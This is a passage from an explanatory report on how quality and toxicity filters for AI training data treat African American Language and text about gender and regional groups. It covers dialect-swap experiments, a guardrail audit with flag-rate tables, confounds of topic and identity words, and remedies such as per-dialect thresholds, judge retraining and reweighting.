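Six of the 16 filters depend on a language model's judgments: FineWeb-Edu's student classifier, AskLLM (which prompts a model to rate text) and QuRating's four criteria. The other ten are language detectors, toxicity classifiers and filters built from reference texts. At least five of the six model-based filters favored mainstream English, because only three of the 16 filters did not, and two of those were classifiers trained to recognize Wikipedia-like text.

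It is surprising that Wikipedia classifiers are the exceptions, since other filters give higher scores to encyclopedic writing. The reason may be music, because many of the texts that the detector labeled African American were about rappers, and Lucy and colleagues found that a Wikipedia classifier gives high scores to websites about music.

Deas and colleagues show the gaps between the two varieties only as standardized scores in a chart, which doesn't reveal how many texts each filter would remove. Their counts for whole corpora give a better idea of the size of the effect:

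| Corpus | Documents labeled African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, lightly filtered | 0.18% |
| C4 before its list of banned words | 0.11% |
| C4 after the list | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

C4's word list removed 37% of the documents with this label but only 8% of all documents. The drop from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu is much larger. The labeled documents' share fell from 0.03% to about 0.001%, which means the educational filter kept them at about a thirtieth of the rate for all documents.

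This drop can't all be due to dialect, because the labels are unreliable. Three native speakers checked a sample from C4 and found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts with the detector's lowest confidence scores and 23% of those with its highest. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names. At least 12% of the labeled documents in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. An educational filter would reject song lyrics and search terms in any dialect.

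A second experiment confirms that the kind of text matters. The team ran the filters on African American Language from recorded conversations, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were most likely to keep the conversations, and 12 were more likely to keep the tweets than the lyrics. But transcripts of conversations are scarce online, so a filter that tends to keep them does little to retain everyday African American speech in a web corpus.

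### The same content in two dialects

As with writing style, the effect of dialect can be isolated by comparing versions of a text that differ in nothing else. For example, one version of the faucet post might read "You don't need no plumber. The washer done wore out" and the other "You don't need a plumber. The washer has worn out." If readers who know both varieties find the versions equally useful, any gap in the scores comes from the dialect.

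Researchers have run such tests on language-model judges, though not with the rubrics that developers use to filter training text. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American Language and crowd workers' rewrites of them in standard English. Three models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and incoherence. The researchers ran every rating five times and took the majority score.

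The models rated the African American versions lower on intelligence, politeness and articulation and higher on aggression. The gap grew when a model rated both versions side by side and when the prompt named the dialects. These traits aren't filtering criteria, but a model that rates a dialect as less articulate would probably also score it lower on writing quality, and one that rates it as more aggressive might score it higher on toxicity.

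The side-by-side result suggests that comparing pages might make a dialect penalty worse than rating them individually would. Wettig and colleagues got more accurate rankings of writing style from comparison, but their test wasn't designed to detect this effect. The dialect contrast would be less obvious in a typical QuRating pair, which consists of two unrelated pages, than in two versions of the same tweet.

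*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on African American Language than on mainstream English. They also often scored the mainstream version higher. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six language models favored standard English continuations even after text in African American English. The dialect's sentence structure triggered this preference more strongly than its other features did. A filter could therefore penalize text in African American English even if it contains no slang or unusual spelling.

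The most reassuring figures come from Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*. They gave three small open models a toxicity rubric with five levels and had them score the same statements in 60 language varieties, including 11 of English. On average, the models reached 96% on a measure of dialect consistency:

consistency = 1 − average gap between accuracy on the standard variety and accuracy on each dialect.

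But this measure compares only how often a judge is right in standard English and in a dialect. A judge that was right about half the statements in standard English and about the other half in a dialect would score 100%, even though every right verdict had become wrong and every wrong one right. The models agreed with human ratings only 49% of the time, so many verdicts could have changed in this way. The measure also does not show whether the judges rated dialects as more or less toxic than standard English.

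Software produced most of the dialect versions, using machine translation or grammatical rules. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites evidence that synthetic dialect text makes these biases look smaller than they are in real text. The results are therefore weak evidence that toxicity judges treat dialects equally.

### An audit of four filters and three guardrails

A filter can also disadvantage people by removing text about them. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) studied this using English sentences from Common Crawl that mention a gender or a region of the world.

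Researchers tested four filters for pretraining text: a list of slurs called Hatebase, the word list used for C4, the toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit forums. None of these filters uses a rubric. The researchers also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content. Guardrails use written categories of harm, so they resemble judge models more closely than the filters do, but their developers built them to moderate conversations, not to select training text.

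The systems often disagreed. Two modern guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, had a kappa of 0.60 with each other. Both agreed more closely with C4's simple list of sexual words (0.50 each) than with the third guardrail, Llama Guard (0.34 for MD-Judge and 0.30 for Qwen3Guard). Llama Guard had a kappa of 0.25 with C4's list. The other three filters agreed only weakly with every guardrail.

The table shows the percentage of sentences that each system flagged, by the group they mention.

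| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| C4's word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

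C4's list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Two of the other three filters showed little difference. The third, Hatebase, showed the opposite pattern, which Stranisci and colleagues attribute to its lack of slurs against transgender people.

#### What the flag rates measure

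These percentages come from an unusual sample, so they are not removal rates for ordinary web text. According to the paper, at least one of the four filters had flagged each of the 72,659 sentences in the sample. That can't be quite right, because the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions would then add up to at least 100%, and they add up to only 77%. But the sample was still clearly unusual, because a word list that flagged half of all ordinary sentences would flag almost every web page.

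A rate from a preselected sample shows which filter tends to catch a group's sentences, but not what share of all the group's sentences it catches. Suppose the four filters together flag 5% of all transgender mentions on the web and 10% of all cisgender mentions. If the table's percentages described those flagged sentences, C4's list would catch 3.8% of all transgender mentions and 4.9% of all cisgender mentions, reversing the gap. Measuring the real gap would require a random sample of sentences about each group.

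The Central American result needs even more caution. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of these sentences, compared with 26.2% for the other regions. The paper gives no count for Central America, and the sample could be small, since all 17 regions together had 9,975 sentences and the team analyzed regions with as few as 50. The sentences may also be very similar to one another. C4's list of sexual words flagged nearly all of them, while the slur list and HateBERT flagged almost none. Sexual advertising copied across many websites would produce this pattern, and ordinary writing about Central America probably wouldn't. The paper reports no test of this explanation.

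#### What the annotators would keep

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those guardrails flagged. They disagreed with each other on 15% of the sentences, which gives a kappa of 0.46.

Those figures suggest that most flags are false alarms, but the sample exaggerates the problem because the team deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and flags are least reliable there. If the two students removed similar shares, their agreement figures imply that each removed about a sixth of the whole sample. They therefore seem to have kept flagged sentences about as often as sentences in the sample overall, so the flags were nearly useless here, though that may not be true of typical web text. Two students also can't represent the range of views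 about what is harmful, and they judged single sentences, while most developers filter whole documents.

### Three causes that look alike

A filter may remove more text by or about a group because it wrongly scores the group's dialect as poor writing, because it treats words for the group as signs of harm, or because text about the group appears more often alongside real abuse. Each cause calls for a different remedy, but comparing removal rates can't show which causes are responsible.

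Comparing matched versions of a text in two dialects, as the tweet experiment did, isolates the effect of dialect. Deas and colleagues compared web texts that also differed in subject and length, so their results can't separate the effect of dialect from those of the other differences. The African American texts averaged 510 words or tokens and the mainstream ones 785, and some filters favor longer documents.

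A researcher can test whether a filter reacts to identity words by changing only those words in a sentence. "My transgender neighbor fixed the faucet" and "My tall neighbor fixed the faucet" are equally harmless, so a higher toxicity score for one would be an error. The Stranisci audit compared different sentences about different people, so it can't show whether a word such as "transgender" by itself raised the scores.

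Topic can produce a large gap even if a filter ignores identity words completely. Suppose a screen flags 90% of sexual advertisements and 10% of other sentences, whichever group they mention:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual advertisements | 600 | 200 |
| Other sentences | 400 | 800 |
| Advertisements flagged | 540 | 180 |
| Other sentences flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Total flagged out of 1,000 | 580 | 260 |

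The screen flags group A more than twice as often, though it treats the same kind of sentence in the same way for both groups. To detect this, a researcher would have people label each sentence by topic and harmfulness, then compare the groups within each category. The most important comparison is between harmless sentences on the same topic. If the screen flags 10% of them for both groups, the overall gap comes from the mix of sentences in each group's text. If it flags 30% for one group and 10% for the other, it makes more errors on the first group.

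The causes can also combine. If the word "transgender" appears mostly in pornography in a student classifier's training data, the classifier may treat the word as a sign of pornography and flag medical articles that use it.

### Text that harms the group it mentions

Removing text about a group doesn't always harm that group. Lucy and colleagues point out that some website owners would rather not have their pages used for training. In the BabyLM experiment, removing toxic sentences made small models less likely to prefer stereotypes.

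Deas and colleagues found further support for removal. Their three native speakers judged 28.9% of the African American texts that survived C4's word list inappropriate for a model to produce, and thought 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. Both shares were higher before filtering, so the list did remove some harmful text. The speakers also thought 51% of the surviving texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to be by native speakers. Some were social media posts by companies imitating the dialect. Training on more such text would teach a model a caricature of African American speech.

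But people who speak the dialect may not agree about which texts to remove. The three annotators had a kappa of 0.19 on whether a text was appropriate. Their kappa on whether it reinforced a stereotype was −0.02, which is no better than chance.

The students in the Stranisci audit faced similar conflicts. The team sorted the students' reasons into categories and found 41 sentences that sexualized sex workers and 22 that the students wanted to keep so that sex workers remained visible. Both categories included advertisements for sexual services. The students also wanted to keep 76 sentences for their practical information. Dolma's classifier had flagged one of these, which explained how to examine a wart. There is a good case for removing some of the advertisements but hardly any for removing the wart advice, so a developer should count errors on harmful and harmless text separately for each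 group.

### Remedies and their costs

Checking each group separately is the most direct remedy, but random samples contain too little dialect text for this. At FineWeb's rate, the 500,000 pages that Hugging Face's judge scored would include only about 140 labeled as African American Language, and perhaps 60 of those would really contain the dialect. A filter could misjudge every one without visibly changing its overall accuracy. Developers would have to collect dialect text deliberately and pay speakers to check it. Collecting information about writers also reduces their privacy, and Gururangan and colleagues warn that tracking demographic details on a large scale would be a form of surveillance.

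A developer could also set a lower quality threshold for each disadvantaged dialect. Separate thresholds work fairly well for whole languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) extended the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters to more than 100 languages, kept the top 10% of documents in each, and found no harm to the resulting models' performance on tests of regional and cultural knowledge. But those tests don't measure how well a model understands dialects, and a quota for English doesn't protect African American Language within it. A separate threshold for the dialect would require a detector to identify it, and with the current one, more than half of the extra pages might be search terms and other text without the dialect.

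#### Changing the rubric or the judge

Dropping fluency as a criterion would remove one reason to penalize a dialect. It might barely affect model quality, because Wettig and colleagues found that selecting for writing style hardly improved their models. Dropping coherence would do more harm, since the German coherence filter accounted for nearly half of the total gain from filtering. A rubric could keep coherence and include an instruction to ignore nonstandard grammar. However, Kondapally and colleagues found that prompts meant to reduce bias were often effective but gave inconsistent results from run to run.

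Training the judge may work better. Kondapally and colleagues trained models to give each tweet in African American English the score that its standard English version had received. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the gap between the two dialects on five traits, including intelligence and articulation, when the model rated tweets one at a time. The improvement was less consistent in side-by-side comparisons. Developers who train a student classifier on matched pages to reduce its style bias could add dialect versions of those pages.

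*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested another method, activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Steering shifted the models' dialect preference more than prompting or additional training did. The experiment measured which continuation of a text a model prefers, so steering might not make its quality scores fairer.

Unlike a word list, a more capable judge can take the context of identity words into account, but the guardrails in the Stranisci audit still had the same kind of gap between groups as C4's word list. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish how often their filters flag text about different groups and consult members of those groups.

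#### Reweighting what is left

Reweighting keeps the filter and gives extra weight to the kinds of material it removed too often. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company did this in 2022 for an image generator. Its filters for violent and sexual images had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in captions, but "man" only 6% less frequent. When asked for "a ceo", a model trained on the filtered images drew almost only men, while one trained on the unfiltered images drew some women. OpenAI suspected that the original data more often showed women in sexual contexts and that the filters might also be biased.

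To correct this, OpenAI trained a small classifier to tell whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. Each remaining image then got the weight

weight = P(unfiltered) / P(filtered).

If the classifier gives an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it counts as four copies in training. OpenAI kept the classifier simple so that it would recognize broad categories of images instead of learning the filters' exact rules. After reweighting, the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" were only about one percent.

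Reweighting can restore a group's share of the data but not the content that the filter removed. If a text screen removed frank writing by transgender people about their health and kept news reports about them, reweighting would give the news reports more weight. Reweighting also works badly when the filter has removed most of a group's text. Restoring African American Language to its share in FineWeb would mean repeating the 16,000 labeled documents in FineWeb-Edu about 30 times. The German models showed no harm after seven passes through filtered text, but nobody has shown that 30 passes would be safe.

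For its next image generator, OpenAI made its filters for sexual images less selective. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this gave the company more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women. But more sexual images could then enter the training set, so OpenAI had to rely more on safeguards that act after training, such as having ChatGPT refuse certain requests.
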